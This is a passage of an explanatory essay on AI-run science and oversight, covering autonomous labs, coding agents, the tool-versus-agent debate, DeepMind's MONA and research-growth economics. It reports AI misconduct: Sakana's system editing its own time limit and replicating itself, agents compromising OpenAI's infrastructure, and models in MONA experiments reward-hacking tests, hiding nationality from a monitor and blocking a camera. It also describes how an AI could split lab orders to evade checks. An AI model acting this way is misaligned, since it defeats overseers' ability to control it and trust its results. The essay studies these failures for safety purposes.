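In the caffeine experiment, caffeine alone reduced yeast growth by 53.4 percent, while arginine alone reduced it by only 2.5 percent per millimolar (a unit of concentration). When the yeast received both, each millimolar of arginine cut growth by 19 percent beyond the separate effects, as the hypothesis predicted. Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses and found the predicted effect on resistance for three. For some of the others, they found strong effects in the opposite direction, which can be just as informative.

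One of the three successes shows why a correct prediction doesn't prove the explanation behind it. The hypothesis was that more glutamate inside the cells would make them more sensitive to a substance called spermine. Adding glutamate did make them more sensitive, but the amount inside the cells did not rise. The cells may have turned it into something else that caused the effect. The system could detect this mismatch because it measured the cells' chemistry as well as their growth.

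Another success came from a second round, in which the system used earlier results to choose a new compound. It picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock, which partly protected the yeast from formic acid. The ninth hypothesis needed no new experiment because the database already held the relevant results, and they did not support it.

People prepared solutions, occasionally moved plates, and carried files between computers that were not networked. They also checked every experimental plan for safety before the robots ran it. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that people contributed no intellectual input beyond defining the system's scope and limits. That exception is large, because the system considered only hypotheses the laboratory could test.

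King's group is also developing Genesis, which is meant to run 1,000 full cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, although parts of it were incomplete when *Genesis* (2024) described it. If a person spent five minutes checking the safety of each plan, reviewing a day's plans would take about 83 hours. *Scientific slop* suggests that people may become supervisors, auditors or approvers of machine-generated research cycles. At the speed planned for Genesis, they could approve only general rules or a sample of the plans.

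### Language models that design experiments for robots

A language model can also write the machines' instructions itself. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built an early example, Coscientist, on GPT-4 in 2023. It is unrelated to Google's system. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes how it combined literature searches, planning, running code and designing experiments. It wrote code for a liquid-handling robot, and when it used the wrong name for a command, it consulted the robot's documentation and corrected the code.

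*GPT-Lab* (2023) describes another early robotic chemistry laboratory that needed more help. Its language model often gave inaccurate outputs, so the developers had to add automatic checks and retries.

Models are far more capable now, but they are not always given more freedom to act. In 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, and OpenAI announced the results in February 2026. Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the machines, and GPT-5 could only choose what to put into the wells.

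The goal was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The method mixes a bacterial extract, DNA that carries the instructions for the protein, and other ingredients such as salts and amino acids. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each. GPT-5 designed the plates, and a program rejected any design that used unavailable ingredients or forbidden volumes. Robots ran the accepted designs, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

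In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 recipes. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best previously published result of $698, and the yield per litre was 27 percent higher. Smith and colleagues took the comparison figures from the earlier publication and did not run both recipes side by side.

GPT-5 accounts for only part of the drop in cost. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier recipe. The machines added a fixed volume of each to every standard reaction, and those amounts were already smaller than in the earlier recipe. The published figures imply that the new mixture costs about $1,280 a litre, down from $1,676, and that using less extract and DNA accounts for more than four fifths of the difference. The rest of the saving per gram of protein comes from the higher yield,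 but Ginkgo improved the extract and DNA partway through the project, which probably raised the yield too. GPT-5's contribution is easier to see in the other ingredients, whose cost per gram of protein fell from $60 to $26.

People prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies throughout. They also made changes in response to what GPT-5 wrote in its laboratory notebook. When it wrote that copies of the same recipe gave very different results, staff adjusted the stock solutions, and the typical variation on a plate fell from over 40 percent to 17 percent. GPT-5 also repeatedly recommended ingredients that the laboratory did not have. Staff asked it to rank them and bought the ones they could find, several of which ended up in the best recipes.

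Some of these recommendations were impressive. Before anyone had shown GPT-5 the earlier team's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that made that team's recipe cheap. In later rounds, it could read the paper and search the internet.

Other systems choose their ingredients more directly. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AutoDNA, which builds strands of DNA one letter at a time. When the yield was still too low, its AI agents decided to add a detergent, Tween-20, and use more of several existing ingredients. The average yield per step reached 97.7 percent on a test sequence of eight letters. At that rate, about 83 percent of eight-letter strands would be complete (0.977⁸ ≈ 0.83), but only about 10 percent of hundred-letter strands. Adding an ordinary detergent is a small surprise, but the agents had changed the ingredients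 as well as their amounts.

### The A-Lab and the materials that were not new

The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows how a laboratory can run its experiments successfully and still misread the results. Its robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 targeted new materials in 17 days.

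A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software compared each product's pattern with the one expected from the target material, and estimated how much of the powder was the target. But in 2024 chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Their main objection was that the predicted targets gave each element its own positions in the crystal, while in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Such a disordered material, which chemists may already know, can produce almost the same X-ray pattern as the predicted one. The critics thought this explained about two thirds of the claimed successes. They also argued that automatic analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable. The original team defended the laboratory's achievement,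 but *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that *Nature* later corrected the paper.

The robots behaved as expected, baking the powders they were supposed to bake. The error came from interpreting the patterns and deciding what counted as new. In an autonomous laboratory, an interpretation also controls what happens next, so a mistake can cause the software to stop trying recipes before it has made the target, or to waste days on further attempts after it has succeeded.

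The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson, though people still set its direction. It stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out. The robots can't always recover, so a graduate student may get an alert at night, check the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Stopping makes sense after a spill, which anyone can see, but a misread X-ray pattern does not set off an alarm.

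### Research that stays inside a computer

Some AI scientists need no laboratory because they study machine learning, where experiments are programs. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system by the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes an idea, writes and runs the code to test it, writes a paper and reviews it. *The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven systems and lists only Sakana AI's as fully automating all four stages.

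In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by a second version of the system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The success was modest, because workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do, but the reviewers had judged the paper alongside human work.

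A system like this also acts on its environment, since computers are part of it, even though the system may seem closer to an oracle than a robotic laboratory does. Sakana's developers had set a time limit on experiments. When some ran over it, the first version tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened. The developers recommended running the system in a sandbox.

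Changing the time limit was a very simple example of a novel means. The developers had thought of the limit as a condition of the experiment, but it was in code that the system could edit. GPT-5 could not do the same with Ginkgo's robots because it could not edit the protocols. In this respect, the purely computational system had more freedom than the one with robots.

The finished paper may not reveal how the results were produced. For example, a system could run an experiment many times and report only the best result. *The more you automate, the less you see* finds that reviewers detect such problems much better when they can inspect the code and the records of the work than when they see only the paper.

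### How an unforeseen means could enter

No system here worked entirely without people. They stepped in at different points, and the systems' limits were in different places too.

| System | When people stepped in | Main limit on what the AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and Co-Scientist | For every physical experiment | No control over equipment |
| Yeast study | For a safety check of every plan, and occasionally to move plates | Fixed procedures and a list of available compounds |
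| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | To handle supplies, and between rounds to improve or add materials | Protocols written by staff and automatic checks on each plate |
| A-Lab | When the robots could not recover from a fault | Equipment and a goal chosen by people |

A list of permitted ingredients limits what a laboratory robot may use, but not what the ingredients do once they are mixed. Two substances that are safe separately may produce heat or a toxic gas together. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 50 ingredients can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. People can write rules for the dangerous combinations they know about, but a system that looks for new reactions is likely to try combinations those rules don't cover.

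Machine code gives a system more freedom than a recipe does. A program that can choose any temperature, order of steps or waiting time can use equipment in ways its owners have not considered. Ginkgo avoided this by keeping GPT-5 away from the protocols. Smith and colleagues say this focused the model on biology instead of debugging.

Even so, the checking program missed one small surprise. Each reaction was supposed to contain 2 microlitres of a standard buffer and have a total volume of 20. In one design, GPT-5 tried to make room for more of the other ingredients by changing the buffer's volume on paper. The resulting reactions exceeded 20 microlitres, which spoiled a plate but endangered no one. The programmers had treated the buffer's volume as fixed but had not made the program enforce this, much as the airline had failed to forbid an upgrade before a change of flight. They then added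 a rule to prevent such changes.

The only other seriously flawed plate that Smith and colleagues found came from an ordinary unit conversion error, which left only two sugars in each well. Two such plates out of 480 is about 0.4 percent. That is a good record for work with a harmless protein, where an error wastes one plate. At the same rate, a laboratory that ran 1,000 designs a day would run about four flawed ones daily, which would be far too many with explosive or infectious materials. The rate also excludes designs that failed the automatic checks, and GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed.

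Tests of laboratory safety knowledge suggest that people should not yet leave safety reviews to AI models. On LabSafety Bench, whose results appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, none of the models tested on identifying hazards scored above 70 percent. Newer models would probably do better. But the test measures whether a model recognises a hazard when asked about it, and a model running an autonomous laboratory must also notice hazards while pursuing another goal.

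An AI system that could buy supplies or use remote laboratories could act beyond one building. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 produced a shopping list, but people decided what to buy. If GPT-5 had been able to place orders itself, the list would have been an action rather than an answer. Ginkgo's Boston laboratory also accepts experiments as data files from customers elsewhere, so an AI system with no robots of its own could run physical experiments there if it had an account and a way to pay. It might also divide a procedure between several laboratories so that each received only a harmless part. None of the systems described here has done this, but checks on individual orders would be poor at detecting it.

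When a laboratory joins hypothesis and experiment in one loop, users can still tell which steps produce content and which are actions, but they can no longer judge an answer before it has any effect. A design for a plate may be a novel answer even if running it is an entirely familiar means, as it was for nearly all of GPT-5's recipes. The laboratory now runs the novel design directly, and the only protection comes from what the checking program and the fixed procedures rule out.

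The loop also affects how the system selects its answers. GPT-5 looked for recipes that would do well when the robots tried them, so by the selection criterion it was acting on an environment. Its users wanted this, as long as that environment was the contents of the wells. But the laboratory used fluorescence to measure the protein, so the score also depended on how brightly each well glowed. A search of this kind could in principle find an ingredient that glows by itself, just as Layzell's circuits scored well by picking up radio waves. Measuring the protein by a second method that doesn't rely on light would show whether this had happened.

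## Whether the line holds when systems carry out their own plans

A computer program written by an AI system is an answer until a computer runs it, when it becomes an action. Running it takes only a computer, and the system that wrote it often has access to one. GPT-5's recipes at Ginkgo also became actions, but only with robots, supplies and staff-written procedures.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run code in one loop. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's record has no date. An agent might write a test that reproduces the crash, run it, read the error message, change a line and run the test again. Each version of the code is a proposed answer, and the agent runs it to check whether it is right. Like the extra moves in Tetris, these runs are mainly a way to learn something, but they can have other effects. If the program emails reminders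 to customers, a carelessly written test may send real ones.

Reading the code first helps, but a program also contains instructions for situations that have not come up yet. It might work for a month and then delete the wrong files when a disk fills up.

### Channel, authority and time

People can try to keep a system's answers and actions apart by limiting what it connects to, having someone approve each step, or reviewing a finished plan before the system acts on it. All three work fairly well for short tasks.

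A chatbot that writes code can only display it, while a coding agent usually gets at least a sandbox to run it in. On a longer task, the agent may also need software from the internet, a copy of a database or permission to install the finished program. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 12 percent of the times Claude Code stopped work, it did so to request missing passwords or other access. Each request may be reasonable, but together they can give the agent more access than anyone would have granted at the start.

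People can at least inspect the channel in advance. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an AI system's orchestration code, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools, for how much impact it allows and how much oversight it provides. The score describes the intended limits, which may not hold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, discloses that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. After discovering this, OpenAI shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training on 20 July, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

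Separation by authority is Claude Code's default, since it asks the user to approve every action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. That makes roughly 40 approvals, and the user probably gives the last one less attention than the first. Longer tasks make this problem worse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task that agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, it grows about elevenfold in two years.

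Even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem that doesn't appear in any single step. In the airline task, a supervisor who judged each action separately would have seen a permitted upgrade followed by a permitted change of flight. To object, the supervisor would have needed to ask what the upgrade was for.

Separation by time avoids this difficulty because the reviewer sees all the steps together. But a plan for repairing software depends on what is wrong with it, which the agent may not know until it has run some tests. A vague plan, such as "find the cause, fix it and check that the tests pass", is easy to approve but doesn't describe the fix. A detailed plan is useless if the fault is somewhere else. The agent then has to either ask again, which brings back step-by-step approval, or carry on using its own judgement.

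In practice, people mostly leave execution to the agent. Anthropic's study of sessions found that people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Novel means usually arise during execution. For example, people expected the airline model to try to move the customer's flight, but were surprised by its method.

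Combining the three methods works better than using any one alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could judge the finished repair before it affected anyone. This works for software because an agent can do nearly all of the work on a copy, which isn't possible in a negotiation or an experiment on living cells.

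### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why people might give up these separations even where they work. Half of the argument is economic. Drivers want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Having a person approve a machine's decisions also takes time, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster.

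Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, 90 for the AI and 10 for a reviewer. Removing the reviewer saves only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 19 minutes, and removing the reviewer cuts that to 9. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast, however good its software becomes.

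Reviewers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

The other half of the argument is about learning. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting also lets a system choose what it learns from. If a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, finding its melting point to within one degree would take something like a thousand tests at random temperatures. A system that picks each temperature can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional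 by predicting human moves. It similarly became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that weren't in the human games it had learned from.

This half of the argument is weaker than it seems, because most of Gwern's examples are internal actions that don't affect anything outside the system's computer, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which stored examples to train on. Even the melting-point search doesn't require the AI to control the furnace, since it could ask a technician to try one temperature at a time, and ten requests would be manageable. But a coding agent may run hundreds of tests, and if it had to ask someone to run each one, a repair that now takes minutes could take days. The case for letting it act is therefore again mostly economic.

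*Tools want to become agents* describes another source of pressure, the tool's own answers. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at the work than anything else they own. The best plan may then be one that the AI carries out. This advice could be sound, and the tool could give it without any wish for power.

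### Bounded services

Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the opposite forecast. Gwern's reading list summarises it as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler describes AI as services that each take a defined task and deliver a result using limited time and computing power. A translation service, for example, needs to know a lot about languages but doesn't need long-term plans.

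The same approach could automate the development of AI. Developers gather data, propose designs, train models, test them and look for faults, and a separate system could provide each of these services. If better models improved all these services, progress could become much faster without any single system directing the process or improving itself. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including creating new services. People would still choose the goals, and could compare several systems' answers before using any of them.

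Drexler and Gwern disagree about whether people need general agents to get most of the benefits, and whether competition will make people use such agents anyway. Drexler did not claim that agents were harmless or that nobody would build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

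Drexler's picture has a weak point in how the services are joined together. A person or an AI has to notice that the test results point to a fault in the data, and decide which service to call next. People can do this, but they slow the work down, as the reviewer did in the 19-minute task. An AI that does it starts to look like the general agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary.

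### How much people still review

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy measured how much review people give up. It compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones, and simple tasks with complex ones on the service businesses use to build their own agents.

| Measurement | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
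| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude Code | 5% | About 9% |
| Actions by businesses' agents with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Experienced users approve less but interrupt more, which Anthropic plausibly interprets as a change from checking every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. But users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 percent). These figures show that people are paying attention, but they don't measure how often someone would notice an improper method that seemed to be working.

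The last row of the table is more worrying because people are less involved in complex tasks, where a system is more likely to use an unforeseen method. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Most of the actions carried little risk. In a sample of nearly a million, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Anthropic's later finding about planning and execution covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out automated use, in which people probably make even fewer of the decisions.

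AI companies' own researchers delegate much more. OpenAI wrote in its September report that the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. Its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October figure at $2,400. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Someone trying to watch all of that in one eight-hour day would have about ten seconds for each minute of agent activity.

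OpenAI also estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring consists largely of reading measurements and reporting problems, so it is closer to answering questions. The code for running models has to work with a large existing system, and an agent can make mistakes in many more places.

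People were still heavily involved in the longer tasks. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was about deciding what to work on. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that humans are "still central to AI development".

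These measurements support Gwern's economic argument. Once agents became useful, people connected them to their computers, paid large sums to run them and, with experience, required approval for fewer of their actions. The learning argument has also held up well, since developers now train leading models by having them act in copies of software projects.

Drexler was right about how people would divide the work. At OpenAI, people choose the research directions and assign AI systems tasks that mostly take hours, with success rates that vary by type of task. No single agent runs the research. Each assignment is bounded, but the same general model can monitor a training run, repair a program and summarise the results.

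That difference matters because limiting a system's task does not guarantee limits on how the system carries it out. The agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure were in training, and nobody had given them the long-term goal of taking over computers. A narrow program would have lacked the ability to do this. With a general model, the limits have to come from its surroundings or its training.

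People may not remain in charge of planning either. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about training. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. A person still chooses the task, but the agent makes more of the decisions within it.

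### Training on approval, one step at a time

If people cannot review every step while an agent works, developers might instead change which strategies it learns during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their senior author, Rohin Shah, took part in the debate about whether hard tasks require agents.

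In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each action for the total reward it will lead to, I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ, where Iₖ is the reward at step k. It can therefore learn to take an early action that brings no reward itself but makes a later reward larger. This is how systems learn both to plan and to prepare an exploit several steps ahead.

MONA trains each action on I + A. I is the immediate reward for that step alone, and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Training works like this:

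1. The system takes one step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The overseer judges whether the step seems useful for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to I + A.
4. The system takes its next step, and nothing it earns there changes how it learned the first one.

The system can still follow long plans, because the overseer rewards steps that serve a sensible plan. But a strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee earns no extra reward, even if it would have produced an excellent score.

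In the first experiment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for the solution, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not thorough. This score counted a tenth as much as the score for passing the tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both count as fully correct, and the program passes all of the easy ones but only 60 percent (a made-up figure) of the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests themselves, which are both 0.1, so it gives the system no reason to make the tests easy.

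The real results followed this pattern. The model given ordinary training wrote tests that were trivial to pass, and programs that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower score during training but wrote better programs. Both models tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

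Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described this as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect anything. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

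In the last experiment, a simple simulation, a program had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Programs trained to look far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then scored twice, while the program trained with MONA scored once, as intended.

All three settings were artificial. The language tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. The experiments show that the method can work when the exploit is known, but no one has run a comparable test on long tasks with a leading model.

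The method also requires the overseer to approve steps based on whether they look sensible in advance. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The hidden signals came back, because a summary could now be approved for influencing that copy. Bengio's Scientist AI follows a similar rule to the original method, in that its training does not depend on what happens after people read its answers.

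Because of this restriction, a system trained with MONA will almost always score lower than one trained on results. If the overseer could judge perfectly how an expert would do from each position, the system would be at least as good as the expert, and possibly better. But Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could find AlphaGo's move 37, since no human overseer would have seen the point of the move in advance. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct. That advice seems less sound after the break-ins of July 2026.

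MONA therefore does not separate novel answers from novel means, though it comes close in some cases. A step lasts until the system receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a long chain of reasoning that ends in a Lean proof can count as one step. Lean's kernel can score the proof at once, however strange it is. Strategies that need several steps in the environment, such as blocking the camera, get no reward unless the overseer understands their purpose and approves.

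In other cases MONA gets the distinction wrong. It would probably discourage Move 37, even though that was a novel answer that worked by familiar means. It also does not prevent an exploit that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected result. The overseer has to catch such exploits directly.

Developers can make such tricks easier to catch by using shorter steps, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough that the system can't do serious harm in any one of them. Nobody knows how short that is for a very capable system. Shorter steps also leave less room for surprising answers, because the overseer has to see why each piece of work is worth doing before the result exists. Nobody yet fully understands the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, and an overseer who had to approve each link might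 well have stopped it early.

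## How much economic and scientific value answers alone could deliver

Economists who study long-run growth usually trace it to new ideas, and an idea is a kind of answer. In Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth, ideas are special because any number of people can use the same one at once. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every farmer can use the same improved method of ploughing. A system that did nothing but produce such methods could therefore make many people richer, as long as they used them.

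### Discoveries and growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026). The paper mentions the worry that new ideas are getting harder to find, and the hope that AI will be an "Invention of a Method of Invention". A better way of inventing things would raise output repeatedly, rather than once as an ordinary invention does.

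Even a small increase in productivity growth would matter if it lasted. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) compares growth of 1.8 percent a year with growth of 2.6 percent. After 10 years, the faster economy is only about 8 percent larger. After 150 years, living standards have risen about 15-fold at the slower rate and about 50-fold at the faster one.

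Karnofsky recommended tools over agents in 2012. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he describes a much more ambitious kind of AI, which can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and it could be one system or many. He thinks it could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, because the number of human researchers would no longer limit progress.

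PASTA, as defined, might or might not have goals of its own. Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that it would, because of how developers might train it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself and keeping whatever helped it win. Evolution similarly kept whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people care about many other things. A system that learned science by trial and error might also end up with goals nobody had chosen.

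PASTA would do more than answer questions, whether or not it had goals, because the human activities behind most discoveries include experiments. The same is true of the AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition Amodei repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures it as a virtual biologist that does everything a human biologist does, including running experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He predicts that it could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

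An answer-only system could suggest each experiment and let people decide whether to run it, but over several years it would in effect be directing the laboratory.

Amodei does not think intelligence can speed up everything. Experiments take time, some data do not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He suggests asking how much more progress each extra bit of intelligence would bring, a question Jones took up. An economist might similarly ask what a farm gains from one more worker.

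### The part of research that is not thinking

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The scientists spend 30 days thinking (reading, choosing a hypothesis and analysing results) and 70 days growing cells, taking measurements and waiting. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, it takes 3 days instead of 30. The project then takes 73 days, so the scientists finish it 100/73, or about 1.37, times as fast. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take 70 days, and they would finish it about 1.43 times as fast.

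In general, if thinking takes up a share a of the time and AI makes it k times faster, total speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and the argument for removing human reviewers from a fast machine's work relies on the same arithmetic.

| Share of time spent thinking (a) | Speed-up if AI thinks 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
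|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

When a is small, a cleverer machine helps little. Going from ten times human speed to infinite speed saves the 100-day project only three more days. A mathematician, who may spend nearly all the working day thinking, is in the bottom row of the table and has much more to gain.

The formula treats a as fixed, although scientists can reorganise their work once thinking takes little time. They might replace some measurements with calculations, or analyse old data instead of collecting more. The formula also measures only speed, but one cleverer idea could be worth more than ten ordinary ones that arrive sooner. Amodei makes a similar point about CRISPR, which biologists had known about for some 25 years before anyone realised they could use it to edit genes. No experiment needed 25 years to finish,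 and to the extent that the missing piece was an idea, an oracle might have supplied it much earlier.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Jones also accounts for how research money is spent. In rich countries, about a third of it goes on things other than labour, such as machines, materials and buildings. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast in his model, compared with 1.5 times in Amdahl's formula when a is one third.

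The difference comes from what the laboratory does with its savings. If that third of the work had taken 33 of the 100 days, 67 would remain. The laboratory could also move the money it had been spending on the automated third to the remaining tasks, giving them 50% more funding. If speed rises in proportion to spending, the 67 days shrink to about 44, making the whole project about 2.25 times as fast.

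But AI cannot replace a particle accelerator or a building. If it can do only half of the work in that third, the gain falls to 1.44. Both figures also depend on the laboratory being able to speed up its work by spending more. A trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years however many doctors work on it, so the simpler formula is more accurate for that kind of research.

These numbers depend on an assumption about how tasks combine. Take two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and improve one of them a millionfold. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000. The harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/x and 1/y, rises only to about 2, because the unimproved task limits it. Jones uses the harmonic mean in his main examples. He cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found that the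 estimate for the median field was close to the harmonic mean.

That study compared teams that differed in their people, not their machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones's example from his own field seems at least as persuasive. A computer takes a minute to do a large statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better than they did before computers.

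If the harmonic mean is right, the range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones calculates how much progress could speed up if AI became infinitely good at all the work machines do now and also took over some of the research tasks people do. If it took over a quarter of those tasks, progress would be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225 times. AI would have to take over about half of those tasks to make progress ten times as fast, which is Jones's threshold for calling AI transformative.

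The same problem arises when discoveries reach the wider economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In more recent work, Charles Jones calls these essential tasks weak links. Cheap software, for example, doesn't make up for a shortage of houses. If half of what people need becomes ten times as plentiful and the other half doesn't change, the harmonic mean of the two rises to only about 1.8 times its earlier level. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy.

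Jones also helped to write Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which estimates the possible gains field by field from about 207,000 research sessions, a survey and an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives these figures for research output on an unchanged budget:

| Field | With current AI, widely adopted | If AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
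| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Scientists in laboratory fields spend about 40 percent of their research time on physical work. If AI can speed up only the other 60 percent, Amdahl's formula limits the gain to 2.5 times. Anthropic's figure of 3 to 4 times is a little higher, presumably because its model also allows laboratories to reallocate money. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the study presents these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts. The model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses.

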